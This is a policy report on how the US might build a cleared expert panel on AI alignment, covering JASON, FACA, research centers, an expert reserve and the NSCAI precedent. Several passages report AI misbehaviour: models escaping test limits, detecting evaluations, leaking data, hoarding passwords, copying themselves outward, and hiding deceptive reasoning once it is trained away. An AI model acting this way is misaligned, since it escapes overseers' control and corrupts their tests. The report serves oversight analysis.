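# Proposed designs for a security-cleared advisory body on AI alignment

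## What is a cleared advisory body, and why want one for AI alignment?

A cleared advisory body is a group of outside experts who hold security clearances and advise the government on secret matters, without running programs themselves. The best-known American example, JASON, dates from 1960. The United States has no publicly acknowledged counterpart for AI alignment, the question of whether an AI system's behaviour and goals match what its developers and users intend.

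A clearance records the government's decision to trust a person with secrets up to a certain level. Under the need-to-know rule, the holder must also need the particular information for assigned work, so a panel of fully cleared experts with no assignment would see nothing. Assignments come through tasking, a formal request from an agency or Congress to study a stated question. The sponsor is the agency that pays for the study and receives the result. The host is the agency that houses the body and provides its clearances and secure rooms. The sponsor and host have considerable influence over what the experts can see.

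The Defense Department uses "alignment" in a slightly different sense from the one given above. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, quotes the department's lexicon, which treats alignment as a measure of whether models "represent human preferences or values in their behaviors and outputs". A model can be aligned in one sense but not the other. For example, a model that refuses a lawful order on moral grounds may represent somebody's values while failing its user.

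The worst outcome of misalignment is loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) separates "bounded" cases, which do great damage and are hard but not impossible to contain, from "strict" ones, which are permanent and end in human extinction. Most of what an advisory body could usefully study is bounded loss of control or much less severe problems.

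### How JASON works

JASON consists of about 70 scholars, most of them academics, and sitting members choose new ones. A study begins when an agency has a question and can fund the work. A non-profit manager prepares the study proposal, hosts the meetings (at least four a year) and coordinates the final report for the sponsor. The manager also provides classified rooms, secure computers and daily security administration, which a scattered group of professors could not easily provide for itself. HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*, a commercial summary of a notice that the Pentagon posted in May 2026, describes this arrangement. The MITRE Corporation was then the manager, under a contract due to expire that August. Citing the need for unbiased research, the Pentagon planned to limit competition for the next contract to federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs)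 and university affiliated research centers (UARCs), which are non-profit or university bodies with long-term government sponsorship.

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a non-profit that has long followed government secrecy, noted in a review of Ann Finkbeiner's history of JASON that the group did not publicise its membership, that it met behind closed doors and that most of its publications were secret. Even so, FAS (2019) described the panel as "widely esteemed" for its independence. When the Pentagon tried to drop JASON in 2019, Congress objected. According to *JASON Abides* (FAS, 2020), legislators told the Defense Department to engage the group "on an ongoing basis", including on ways to defeat "existential and technologically-amplified threats to national security".

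A study of AI loss of control would seem to fit that wording. But JASON takes questions from across the sciences, from any agency that will pay, and there is no guarantee that an agency will pay for this study.

### Why outsiders would need clearances

The argument for an advisory body devoted to alignment starts from a mismatch between access and expertise. Agencies are putting frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, onto networks that outsiders cannot see. The Defense Department's AI strategy of January 2026, which CNAS quotes, accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". That judgment may be sound, but outsiders cannot check it because the evidence about how the models behave on classified work is classified.

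AI companies also hold back some of their models. *After Mythos*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), says that frontier AI companies typically deploy their most advanced models internally before releasing them, or instead of releasing them. These internal models are often more capable than the public ones, so they may carry much greater risks of loss of control. Academics who study the public models are therefore often studying older, less capable systems.

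In July and August 2026, several frontier models broke out of the limits their testers had set and acted against real systems. Researchers could discuss these cases because OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute published accounts of them. If a model did the same thing on a secret network, the logs would presumably be secret too, and the people best able to interpret them might never learn that they existed.

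The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) describes the government's own AI teams as "small, overextended" and places the vast majority of American AI security talent in companies, universities, federally funded research and development centers, and non-profits. Agencies should presumably hire more of these people, but some of the best researchers will not leave their laboratories for a government post. An advisory body would ask them for a few weeks a year instead of a career.

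### Alignment problems on secret networks

CNAS gives several reasons to think misalignment differs from the ordinary software defects that military testing would catch. Greater capability usually helps an unreliable system, but it can make a misaligned one worse: a targeting system that has learned to pick the wrong targets becomes better at finding them. A misaligned system may also pass its tests, because the wrong goal and the right one can produce the same behaviour under test conditions. In one well-known experiment, researchers trained an agent on obstacle courses with a coin at the right-hand end, and the agent learned to go right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still went to the right-hand edge instead of the coin.

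Testing becomes even harder when a model can detect that it is being tested. In some of Anthropic's alignment evaluations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80 percent of the time that it might be in a test, compared with less than 10 percent for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with that awareness, misaligned behaviour increased. Sonnet 4.5 dates from September 2025 and is well behind the current frontier, so the exact figures are a poor guide to today's models, but the problem remains for anyone who relies on test results.

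National security work adds complications. Developers have tended to train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, whereas an intelligence agency needs a model that withholds information from users without the right clearance, and may need one that helps deceive an adversary. The model must do these things only when authorised. War also produces situations unlike any in the training data, and an enemy will try to create more of them. The CNAS paper's examples of failures include a model that leaks material in a misguided act of whistleblowing and one that quietly stores passwords for later use. Its gravest cases are a model that copies itself to outside computers, where its operators lose most of their control over it, and a model that helps build its successors and passes its faults on to them. Agencies could face the self-copying problem early because they are the most likely users of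 models with the strongest offensive hacking skills.

One of the paper's examples shows why specialist advice would be useful. Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning sometimes reveals an intention to deceive. A procurement office without alignment researchers to consult could easily write a sensible-looking rule that rejects any model whose reasoning contains such passages. Developers could then satisfy the rule by training the passages away, which risks leaving the deception in place and removing the best way to spot it.

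CNAS acknowledges two weaknesses in the evidence. When its paper appeared in March 2026, the most severe misbehaviour on record came from contrived experiments, and there had been little research into whether military settings make misbehaviour more likely. The incidents of the following summer weaken the first objection but don't address the second, which researchers can hardly settle without realistic copies of classified systems.

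Many officials seem to share the worry. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed 111 national security practitioners between April and July 2026 for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. Of the respondents, 87 percent were serving or had served in the US government, with a median of ten years' service. One question asked for the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. In its press release, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the think tank words the scenario more strongly, as AI beyond human control "with no way to regain it". The median answer was 33 percent, and 87 percent of those who answered put the figure at 10 percent or higher. (The press release turns the median into a share of respondents, as if a third of them expected the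 event. The report itself is clear that 33 percent is a probability.)

Relying on the number would be a mistake. The middle half of the answers ranged from 15 to 75 percent, which is far from a consensus. The researchers invited 350 people through professional networks and took further suggestions from participants, and they acknowledge that people already interested in AI risk may be overrepresented. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on that risk, funded the survey. However, the survey closed on July 15, before the summer's incidents became public, so those incidents cannot have inflated the answers.

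The written comments bear more directly on an advisory body. Respondents complained that the government cannot independently evaluate AI systems and depends on vendors whose claims it cannot check. Some added that no framework exists for acting on a warning sign of lost control. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues present this last point in their summary as the respondents' clear view, though it rests on optional comments. A panel of advisers would help with the first complaint but only partly with the second, because it could explain what a warning sign means but somebody with authority would still have to act on it.

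### What the White House ordered in June 2026

Current policy on these questions rests on the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5 and which replaced the Biden administration's memorandum on the same subject. It has four pillars. Under "adoption", agencies are to give national security staff the most advanced models without delay. Under "adaptation", they are to fit commercial and open-source systems from a range of suppliers to government use, and build their own where commercial ones are inadequate. "Assurance" covers testing and security, and requires that no company be able to disable or materially alter a system the government depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. "Accountability" rules out censorship, built-in ideological bias and unlawful surveillance, and keeps commanders and agency heads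 responsible for compliance.

The word "alignment" does not appear in the public text, but two of the defined terms come close. "Steerability" is "the ability to shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues a given set of objectives, which is most of what alignment researchers want to achieve. "Controllability" is the ability to monitor what a system does and what results, and to "take corrective action as needed". Loss of control occurs when that ability fails. The White House requires agencies to assure that every AI technology they adopt is designed to have both properties, and tells them to prioritise research to that end. This standard is demanding because developers cannot yet reliably confirm either property in their own models.

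The memorandum gives the Secretary of Defense, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to submit standard testing methods to two White House officials. Everyone involved in that process is inside the government. Another clause starts work on a reserve of non-governmental AI talent to help agencies "as needed", but the public text does not create an outside panel on alignment or direct anyone to design one. The White House also ordered a classified annex, whose contents could in principle differ.

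Readers have disagreed about the memorandum's direction. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, told Breaking Defense that it was no dramatic break with the Biden policy and that it emphasised "the right things about testing, steerability, and controllability". Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, took it as one of two signs that the administration was growing more careful. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, took the opposite view in the title of its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). On either reading, the agencies must judge steerability and controllability for themselves, so the dispute has limited bearing on the need for an advisory body.

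### What people have proposed, and what they have left open

Nobody appears to have published a full proposal for a standing, cleared panel on AI alignment, under the name "a JASON for AI" or any other. Related ideas each include some parts of such a panel.

The proposal whose setup most resembles a cleared advisory body is a memo in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. It proposes that the Defense Department assign federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) to assess frontier models against classified benchmarks. This would cost roughly $30–75 million in the first year and $20–50 million in each later year. The centers already have cleared staff and secure computers, and AI companies do not pay them. However, the benchmarks concern hacking ability, and the centers would run set tests without a mandate to question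 whether those tests were the right ones.

Other proposals would create government offices, which might make good clients for an advisory body but are not advisory bodies themselves. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), which grew out of a roundtable at the Capitol, offers for discussion a coordination hub modelled in part on the National Counterterrorism Center, along with more government capacity for independent testing. The federation's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a center that would address risks including loss of human control. An article in War on the Rocks, an online national security magazine, calls for an "AI Threat Fusion Center", a classified two-way channel between government and industry that would give priority to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

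The CNAS proposal is the closest to a standing panel in the people it would use. CNAS wants the government to clear experts in advance through its existing contracts with AI developers and keep them on standby for rapid use in a crisis. Unlike members of a standing panel, experts supplied through a developer's contract may have to judge their own employer's product. They would also be called only once a crisis was recognized, while the misalignment the paper describes mostly involves faults that go unnoticed until late.

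Anyone writing the missing proposal would have to choose the body's host, agenda, protections, and publication rules. The main candidates for host are the Defense Department, the intelligence community, the Energy Department with its national laboratories, and a civilian standards institute, and each would give members access to different files. The body could study only the questions it is assigned, or it could also have self-tasking, the authority to study questions nobody asked it. It would also need protection from its sponsor, who can respond to an unwelcome finding by declining to buy another study. Its reports could pair a public text with a classified annex, but members who have held secrets must also submit their own related writing to prepublication review, in which the government checks a text before it may appear. That requirement may determine whether researchers whose careers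 depend on publishing join.

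## What legal forms could the body take?

The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) of 1972 governs most outside groups that advise federal agencies collectively, so an agency could not simply gather a dozen professors in a secure room each month and ask for joint recommendations on alignment. It could set up a committee under the Act or use one of three arrangements that usually fall outside it: a contractor-run panel, a standing group inside a federally funded research center, or a pool of experts who advise individually. Congress could also create a temporary commission by statute, with its own rules and end date. Committees, contract panels and research centers already advise agencies on other subjects, and the government has begun to set up a pool. How any of these forms would work for alignment must largely be inferred from the general rules.

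### A committee under FACA

The Federal Advisory Committee Act, now in *Title 5* of the U.S. Code, requires a committee to have authority from Congress, the President or an agency head. An agency head who acts alone must consult the General Services Administration (GSA), which oversees federal advisory committees. The agency head must also formally determine that the committee would serve the public interest, and publish a notice.

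The committee cannot meet until the agency has filed a charter with the agency head and the congressional committees that oversee the agency. The charter sets out the committee's objectives and scope, names the official who receives its reports, and estimates its annual cost and number of meetings. For an alignment panel, the scope would matter most. For example, a charter limited to the accuracy of AI in intelligence analysis would give members little basis for asking whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test.

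The Act also calls for membership that is "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented", and for safeguards against inappropriate influence from special interests or whoever appoints the members. A balanced alignment committee would presumably include researchers who think loss of control is unlikely as well as those who expect it.

The committee may meet only when a federal officer calls or approves the meeting. The officer must chair or attend, can adjourn the meeting in the public interest, and normally approves the agenda. Members could suggest a study of sabotage by coding agents, for example, but an agency that did not want the study could keep it off the agenda. There are two ways around this. Committees that advise the President need approval to meet, but the Act does not require an officer to approve their agendas. Congress can also override the Act's rules in the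 statute that creates a committee, so it could let the committee choose its own studies.

Committee meetings are open to the public by default, but the agency head can close all or part of a meeting by giving written reasons that fit an exemption in federal open-meetings law. One exemption covers classified information. A committee that closes its meetings must still issue a summary of its activities at least once a year. An alignment committee would probably close nearly every substantive session, but outsiders could still learn that it existed, what it was for and roughly what it cost.

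The U.S. Code exempts from the Act any committee that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) establishes or uses. A committee of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the intelligence agencies, is exempt only if the Director determines that national security prevents it from complying. The list of exemptions does not include the Defense Department or its National Security Agency, so an alignment committee at either would have to follow the Act and justify each closed meeting unless another statute exempted it. Congress may still learn about exempt committees. CounselStack's *Budget and Oversight*, a copy of the relevant statute with its amendments, shows that Congress has required reports on the advisory committees of both the CIA and the Director's office, including the reasons for any exemption the Director grants.

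Most committees expire after two years unless whoever created them renews them, though Congress can set a different term for a committee it creates. An agency head can therefore let an unwelcome committee expire. He or she can also ignore its advice, because the Act reserves decisions for the President and federal officers.

### A panel under contract

The obvious model for a contract panel is JASON, which is managed by a non-profit and sells its studies one at a time. The panel's members are not government employees, and the agency buying the studies does not appoint them.

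FACA applies to committees that an agency establishes or "utilizes", and courts have read those words narrowly. In *Food Chemical News v. Young* (1990), a federal appeals court held that FACA did not cover a panel of scientists that a private federation had assembled under a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. The court reasoned that the contractor had set up the panel and the agency did not control it. An agency that hand-picked the members of an alignment panel and ran its meetings would have a weaker argument that FACA does not apply.

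A standing panel could carry out ordinary studies under a type of contract that the Institute for Law & AI proposes for crisis staffing. The government would agree general terms with several contractors in advance and then buy work through quick task orders. These contracts take a long time to set up, so an agency could not improvise one after an incident. The institute also suggests "zero-hour" arrangements, which keep experts on retainer for rapid activation.

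One drawback of falling outside the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) is that its rules on balanced membership, public charters and notice to Congress no longer apply. Only the contract and the non-profit's own rules would prevent most of the members from sharing a research agenda or holding stock in the same developer. The panel also has nothing to study until a sponsor pays.

### A standing group inside a research center

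A contract panel brings scholars together for a few weeks a year, whereas a group inside a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) could have permanent staff, secure computers and continuous access to its sponsor's files. Federal procurement rules give these centers more access to government and supplier data, including sensitive and proprietary data, than ordinary contractors get. That access could be valuable for alignment, since much of the evidence about how a developer trained a model is proprietary. In exchange for this access, the centers accept limits on their outside work. A sponsoring agreement typically runs for up to five years, and the agency reviews its need for the center before renewing. University-affiliated research centers (UARCs) belong to universities, and their sponsor is usually the Defense Department.

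The Federation of American Scientists has proposed that federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) test frontier models. Its memo responds to Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary scheme for models with advanced hacking abilities. If a model crosses a classified threshold, the government asks its developer for up to 30 days' access before the model goes to selected partners. The director of the NSA helps set the threshold and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch mistakes. The federation argues that FFRDCs could provide that check. Their agreements restrict outside work and AI developers cannot fund them, so they have no stake in whether a model crosses the threshold.

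Under the proposal, the agencies would write the benchmarks and the Defense Department would assign each model to a center, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. The developer would give the center direct access to the model. The center would test the model on isolated computers, keep full logs and, in a classified report to its sponsor, grade the model against each standard as above the threshold, below it or undetermined. The NSA director would still make the final decision. The federation borrows this division of labor from FedRAMP, a federal program in which independent assessors examine cloud services and agency officials then decide whether to accept the risk.

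The argument about developer money is good, but it covers only one source of bias. All four centers that the memo names get their income from sponsors among the agencies responsible for the scheme. A center may find it easy to fail a company's model but much harder to tell its sponsor that a test is badly designed, or that a model already in service should be switched off. An alignment panel would have to say such things fairly often. The argument also doesn't automatically apply to UARCs. Many universities take research money from AI companies, so a university center would need its own rule against developer funding.

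A group of a center's employees would also leave out the academics and company researchers whom an advisory body is supposed to reach. The center could hire them as part-time consultants, but the result would closely resemble JASON under MITRE, which runs FFRDCs. The two legal forms differ little, and a designer could reasonably combine them.

### A pool of experts on call

The AI National Security Strategic Reserve, which NSPM-11 ordered in June 2026, is a pool of this kind, drawn from outside talent. Section 5(b) of the memorandum gave the director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, 120 days to "initiate efforts to establish" it. OPM could have met the October 3, 2026 deadline with little more than a plan. The White House fact sheet on the memorandum, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), presents the reserve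 as part of the "talent pipeline", which suggests extra staff more than independent advice.

The reserve does not seem to have been operating by early December. On December 1, OPM briefly put a draft recruitment website online by mistake, according to a spokesperson. The best account of the draft is Dagens' *Trump team accidentally leaks website for DOGE style AI emergency* (2026), which relays reporting by the Washington Sun. The draft invited technology workers to keep their jobs and advise the Defense Department during emergencies. Applicants would need US citizenship and a security clearance. They would probably become special government employees, a status for people who work for the government for no more than 130 days a year. Officials said members would never advise on matters tied to their own employers, but OPM was still working out the conflict-of-interest rules.

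Under the job description, reservists would help leaders understand "where advanced models are reliable, where they fail", which would suit an alignment adviser well. NSPM-11 names no official who decides when agencies need the reserve. The draft website suggests that the Defense Department would be the main user, but it is unclear who has the authority to activate the reserve.

Small Wars Journal (2026) called the concept "novel and untested" and listed clearance delays, intellectual property conflicts and private-sector pay among the obstacles, though the Institute for Law & AI had already proposed a version of it, a reserve corps, in November 2025. Members would hold clearances in advance, train together, and receive pay and job protection similar to those of military reservists. This preparation matters because, by the institute's figures, a Top Secret clearance with access to the most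 sensitive intelligence can take from six months to more than a year, and even the faster hiring routes routinely take three to six months. Many AI researchers are not US citizens and so could not get the necessary clearances, while others own shares in AI companies that they would not want to sell for a few weeks of service.

Even a well-staffed reserve could not replace a panel. Its experts work only when an official notices a problem and calls one of them, and under the need-to-know rule that expert sees only the files for that assignment. Suppose that one reservist examines a model that hid its errors from an Army unit, while another examines the same model after it ignored an instruction at an intelligence agency. Both might give excellent answers without learning about the other case. A reserve on its own has no regular meeting where they could compare findings, no chair who could ask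 for more files and no joint report. Either reservist could raise a concern with the official who called, but the reserve could not decide as a group that the model needed a wider study.

The General Services Administration's rules under the Federal Advisory Committee Act exempt meetings where officials seek advice from each participant individually rather than from the group. If reservists began to meet regularly and issue joint recommendations to an agency, they would probably become an advisory committee, which would need a charter and a federal officer to approve its agenda.

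### A board with legal powers

Some proposals would give outside experts more than an advisory role. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers what safeguards would be necessary if the US government brought the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas, into a single project under its control. It proposes a civilian-led board of technical experts within the project rather than an outside advisory panel. Congress would give the board power to approve or block the training of larger models and their use in the project's own research. Moving past a major checkpoint would require a supermajority. The paper contrasts this board with the four physicists who advised the Manhattan Project's Interim Committee in 1945 but were not full members and could only make non-binding recommendations.

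An advisory body could be modeled on one of the paper's precedents, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent agency that oversees the Energy Department's nuclear weapons facilities. The President appoints up to five experts, subject to Senate confirmation, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The department must give the board access to its facilities and respond to its recommendations, but can reject them. Congress could give an alignment panel the same rights to access and a reply, but no veto. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that choosing members would be harder than in nuclear safety because people disagree about what counts as expertise in AI risk. In one survey the paper cites, most AI experts had not heard of basic concepts in catastrophic risk.

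### How the four forms compare

These are the usual rules, and Congress could change most of them by statute. The entries for the reserve are provisional because OPM has not published final terms.

| Form | Who appoints members | Who approves topics | What is open | How it can end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACA committee | The President or an agency head, unless a statute provides otherwise | A federal officer, within the charter; no agenda approval for committees that advise the President | The charter, an annual summary and any unclassified sessions; CIA committees are exempt | The charter lapses after two years without renewal, unless Congress has set another term |
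| Contract panel | The managing non-profit or the sitting members | The sponsor, by paying for a study | Whatever the contract and the sponsor allow | The agency cancels the contract or lets it expire |
| Group inside an FFRDC or UARC | The center's managers | The sponsor, through its work orders | The center's existence and any reports that the sponsor releases | The sponsor stops funding the group or does not renew its agreement with the center |
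| Strategic Reserve | Probably OPM, which drafted the recruitment website | The official who calls on an expert | Not settled | The President rescinds the order, or agencies stop calling |

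## What does the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence show?

Congress has also used another legal form, the temporary commission, to get outside advice on AI. Section 1051 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2019 established the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which closed in October 2021. Its 15 members included technology executives, academics and former officials, and it received classified briefings. The NSCAI is therefore a close precedent for a cleared advisory body, although it focused much more on national competitiveness and military adoption of AI than on alignment.

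### How Congress set it up

Congress appointed most of the commission's members. According to *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in a lawsuit over the commission's records, the chairs and ranking members of six congressional committees chose twelve members, the Secretary of Defense chose two, and the Secretary of Commerce chose one. The six committees included the two on armed services, which write the defense authorization act each year. Representative Elise Stefanik, whom the American Institute of Physics called the key lawmaker behind the commission, chaired an armed services subcommittee. Most members were therefore advising the committees that had picked them and could turn their advice into law.

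This arrangement has a legal weakness. Under the Constitution, only the President, the courts and department heads can appoint federal officers, and in the lawsuit the government suggested that members of Congress could not fill seats in an executive-branch body. EPIC, the privacy group that had sued, replied that the commission was purely advisory, and the judge left the question open. Congress could probably use the same method for an alignment panel that only gives advice. If congressional leaders chose the members of a board with power to block the training of a model, the appointments would be much harder to defend in court.

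Congress funded the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence with $10 million from the Defense Department's appropriation but kept it outside the department. Its *Staff List* names 44 people apart from interns, 29 of them in research and analysis. In the *Letter from the Executive Director*, Yll Bajraktari thanked agencies for lending civilian and military staff and recalled "countless briefings—classified and unclassified". Some members, such as vice chairman Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, presumably held clearances from earlier government work. An alignment panel that drew mainly on university researchers would have fewer members who already held clearances and would probably take longer to start.

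Even the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence started slowly. Congress created it in August 2018 with an end date of October 2020, but according to the *Preface* to its final report, work began only in the spring of 2019, when roughly a quarter of its planned term had passed. The initial report, due within 180 days, came out in July 2019, and the interim report, due that August, came out in November. Congress then gave the commission an extra year.

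### EPIC v. NSCAI

In its first year, the commission published no meeting notices, agendas or minutes. EPIC asked the Defense Department for records in February 2019 and asked the commission in September. EPIC wanted drafts, working papers and minutes, along with advance notice of meetings and access to them. It received nothing and sued on September 27. By then the commission had met at least 13 times and received more than 100 briefings.

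The first dispute was over whether the commission was subject to the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request existing records from a federal agency. The government argued that the commission was not an agency because it had no real authority of its own. In December 2019 Judge Trevor McFadden rejected that argument based on the text of the statutes. FOIA covers any "establishment in the executive branch", and Congress had described the commission in those terms. He relied on a 1990 appeals court decision that applied FOIA to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board for the same reason. He also noted that the defense act that created the AI commission had created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission and expressly exempted it from FOIA.

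After the court ruled that the commission was an agency under FOIA, the government argued that an agency could not also be an advisory committee under FACA. In June 2020 the judge rejected this argument in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). FOIA defines "agency" more broadly than other federal laws do. Under the narrower definition, an agency needs "substantial independent authority", such as the power to make binding decisions or compel testimony. The commission could only review and recommend, so it was an agency under FOIA and an advisory committee under FACA. Congress had also exempted the Solarium Commission from FACA, but not the AI commission. It did not add an exemption when it extended the AI commission's life, although the same act exempted an advisory board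 for the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs spy satellites.

The government's other argument matters more for an alignment panel. FACA does not apply to a group made up wholly of full-time or permanent part-time federal employees, and the commission's members were federal employees. The judge found that they were temporary rather than permanent, because their jobs would end with the commission, and "intermittent" rather than part-time, because they had day jobs and met in full session only every other month. On this reasoning, an agency could not escape FACA by putting outside researchers on its payroll for a few weeks a year. A district court's ruling does not bind other judges, but a designer who wants an exemption would be wise to have Congress write it into law.

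The Federal Advisory Committee Act constrained the commission's independence less than it would an ordinary committee's, because the federal officer who controlled the agenda was the commission's own director of operations. No outside department could use that role to keep a topic off the agenda. Congress could give an alignment panel the same protection by making it an independent body with its own staff.

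Secrecy in AI policy still leads to lawsuits. On September 1, the advocacy group Protect Democracy filed a *Complaint* (2026) seeking the rules by which the government decides which frontier models may be released, when, and to whom. It alleges that the executive branch has built this system since June "almost entirely in secret", nearly the same words EPIC used about the commission in 2019. These are one side's allegations, but an alignment panel that advised on such decisions could expect similar requests.

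### What became public and what stayed secret

The commission began releasing records in January 2020, and in March the court ordered it to process 800 pages a month. It held its first public meeting on July 20, 2020, seven weeks after the FACA ruling. By the time of its final report, it had held five public sessions totaling about 15 hours, posted more than 700 pages of drafts for comment, and released more than 2,500 pages in response to FOIA requests. The commission cited these figures as evidence of its commitment to transparency, but EPIC first had to win twice in court.

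The commission also opened up late. By EPIC's count, it held more than 200 closed meetings with technology firms, defense contractors and others before its interim report of November 2019. It did not ask for public comments until May 2020. Outsiders could still influence the wording of the final recommendations, but members had already settled on the main problems. The case ended in July 2021 with a settlement over EPIC's legal fees.

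Neither ruling put secrets at risk, because both laws exempt properly classified information. Section 1051 required the commission to publish its reports and allowed it to add a classified annex. The commission's *Appendices and Blueprints* lists detailed plans for agencies, draft legislation and a table of funding recommendations, in addition to the 16 chapters of the main report. It lists no classified annex, but one may still exist.

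The commission could argue for research money or better hiring without revealing anything secret. An alignment panel that studied models on classified networks would find it harder to publish as much.

### What the final report said about losing control

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's March 2021 report was mainly about speed. The commission's *Chair and Vice Chair Letter* summed it up: "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era." FedScoop's *In final report, commission makes plea for DOD to field AI fast* took the same message from the report.

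The commission came closest to alignment in a chapter on "justified confidence" in AI systems. The official summary, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Chapter 7*, contains neither "alignment" nor "loss of control". It mostly describes failures of systems that don't perform well enough, which may misclassify inputs, break down in unfamiliar conditions, show bias or be vulnerable to attack. The harder alignment problem is a capable system that pursues the wrong goal and still passes its tests.

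Several of the remedies would still help with alignment. The commission wanted agencies to monitor running systems and to design them so that the failure of one part would do limited damage. It also called for a new approach to testing, research into how models reach their answers, a review mechanism for the riskiest systems, and policies that let individuals raise concerns about irresponsible development. But many of these measures depend on a fault producing some visible sign, and a misaligned model may not produce one.

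In the same chapter, the commission recommended a "standing body of multidisciplinary experts," which is quite close to an advisory panel. The body would sit in the National AI Initiative Office, a civilian office, and advise agencies on responsible AI as needed. Its members would cover ethics, law, economics, cognitive science and technology, including methods of attacking AI systems. The summary mentions no clearance requirement or right to see classified files, so such a panel might have been unable to examine the national security systems that the rest of the report was about.

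The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Artificial Intelligence in Context* briefly discussed more general AI and described existing systems as having "narrow and deep competencies" unlike those of humans. While drafting the report, the commission expected breakthroughs in general AI to be decades away, and many experts would have agreed at the time. But the commission acknowledged in the same chapter that few people five years earlier would have predicted the latest progress in language models, which was a good reason to keep monitoring the field.

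Within a few years, a US-funded study by the company Gladstone AI warned that growing capabilities created a national security risk from "weaponization and loss of control", according to Fox Business' *US-funded report issues urgent AI warning of 'uncontrollable' systems turning on humans*. By contrast, in November 2024 a different congressional commission, on economic and security relations with China, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to pursue artificial general intelligence its top recommendation, as The Washington Times (2024) reported.

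Outside experts with a mandate from Congress will not necessarily study loss of control. Congress asked the NSCAI to cover subjects including competitiveness, research investment, the workforce, military risks, ethics and data standards. Misalignment could have come under military risks or ethics, but the commission did not have to give it much attention. A statute creating an alignment panel should therefore name misalignment as a subject to study.

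### How much became law

The commission had some success in Congress, but there does not seem to be a reliable count of how many of its recommendations became law. The best available statement is the commission's own, from March 2021, that Congress had "already adopted a number of our recommendations" in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2021 and that the executive branch had adopted others. The commission gave no figure and had an interest in a favorable account, and its statement predates any action on the final report.

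Counting the AI provisions in later laws would not fill the gap, because lawmakers had other sources of ideas. For instance, the fiscal 2021 act also created the *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee*, which the Secretary of Commerce was to set up in consultation with the Secretary of Defense, the Director of National Intelligence and others. A proper tally would require tracing each provision to a recommendation and judging whether Congress would have passed it anyway.

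The commission's methods are easier to assess than its score. Between 2019 and 2021 it issued an initial report, two interim reports, two further quarterly memorandums and a series of papers on the pandemic, rather than saving everything for its final report. It approved one set of recommendations to Congress at its July 2020 meeting, in time for that year's defense act. It also supplied draft legislative text and executive orders, so a sympathetic committee did not have to work out how to turn an idea into law. Two of its staff worked on legislative affairs. An alignment panel could copy all of this cheaply, and even a panel with secret findings could draft public legislation on testing or incident reporting.

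### Members with business interests

Several members came from companies that stood to gain if the government bought more AI. The chairman, Eric Schmidt, had been chief executive of Google. VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report* also lists the chief executive of Oracle, Microsoft's chief scientist, the head of AI at Google Cloud, and Andy Jassy, who ran Amazon's cloud business and was about to become the company's chief executive. At the meeting where the commission approved the report, Jassy urged Congress to act on it.

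The most specific criticism came from EPIC, which used records from its lawsuit. Schmidt's ethics disclosure form was 38 pages long, while such forms are usually no longer than about a dozen. EPIC also pointed to an American Prospect article on Schmidt's role in Rebellion Defense, a startup that markets AI systems to the Defense Department. EPIC later criticized the commission's final report for proposing safeguards such as mandatory risk assessments and an independent auditor but no binding limits on the use of AI.

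None of this shows that a member changed a recommendation for private gain. A long disclosure form mainly shows that a member had many interests to disclose, and members with no investments could also have concluded that the country was falling behind. The concern is about a shared outlook. If a third of a commission comes from companies that sell AI or computing power, the group may find buying more AI an attractive answer even if nobody acts improperly.

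The commission does not seem to have replied to the criticism directly. In the *Preface*, it defended itself more generally, saying that its members came from varied backgrounds, worked across party lines, reached consensus and consulted civil society before making recommendations. Consensus is a weak answer, because people with the same interest can easily agree. A more practical defense is that these companies employed many of the people who best understood large AI systems, so a commission without them would have known less.

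That defense is even stronger for alignment, because a few developers hold much of the relevant knowledge. Recusal would help with some of the work, since an Anthropic researcher could sit out a study of an Anthropic model. It would not help when the panel advised on rules for every frontier developer, because all the company members would have a stake in the result. It would probably be safest to call current employees as witnesses rather than make them voting members, though the panel would lose some expertise.

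### Would the same form work for alignment?

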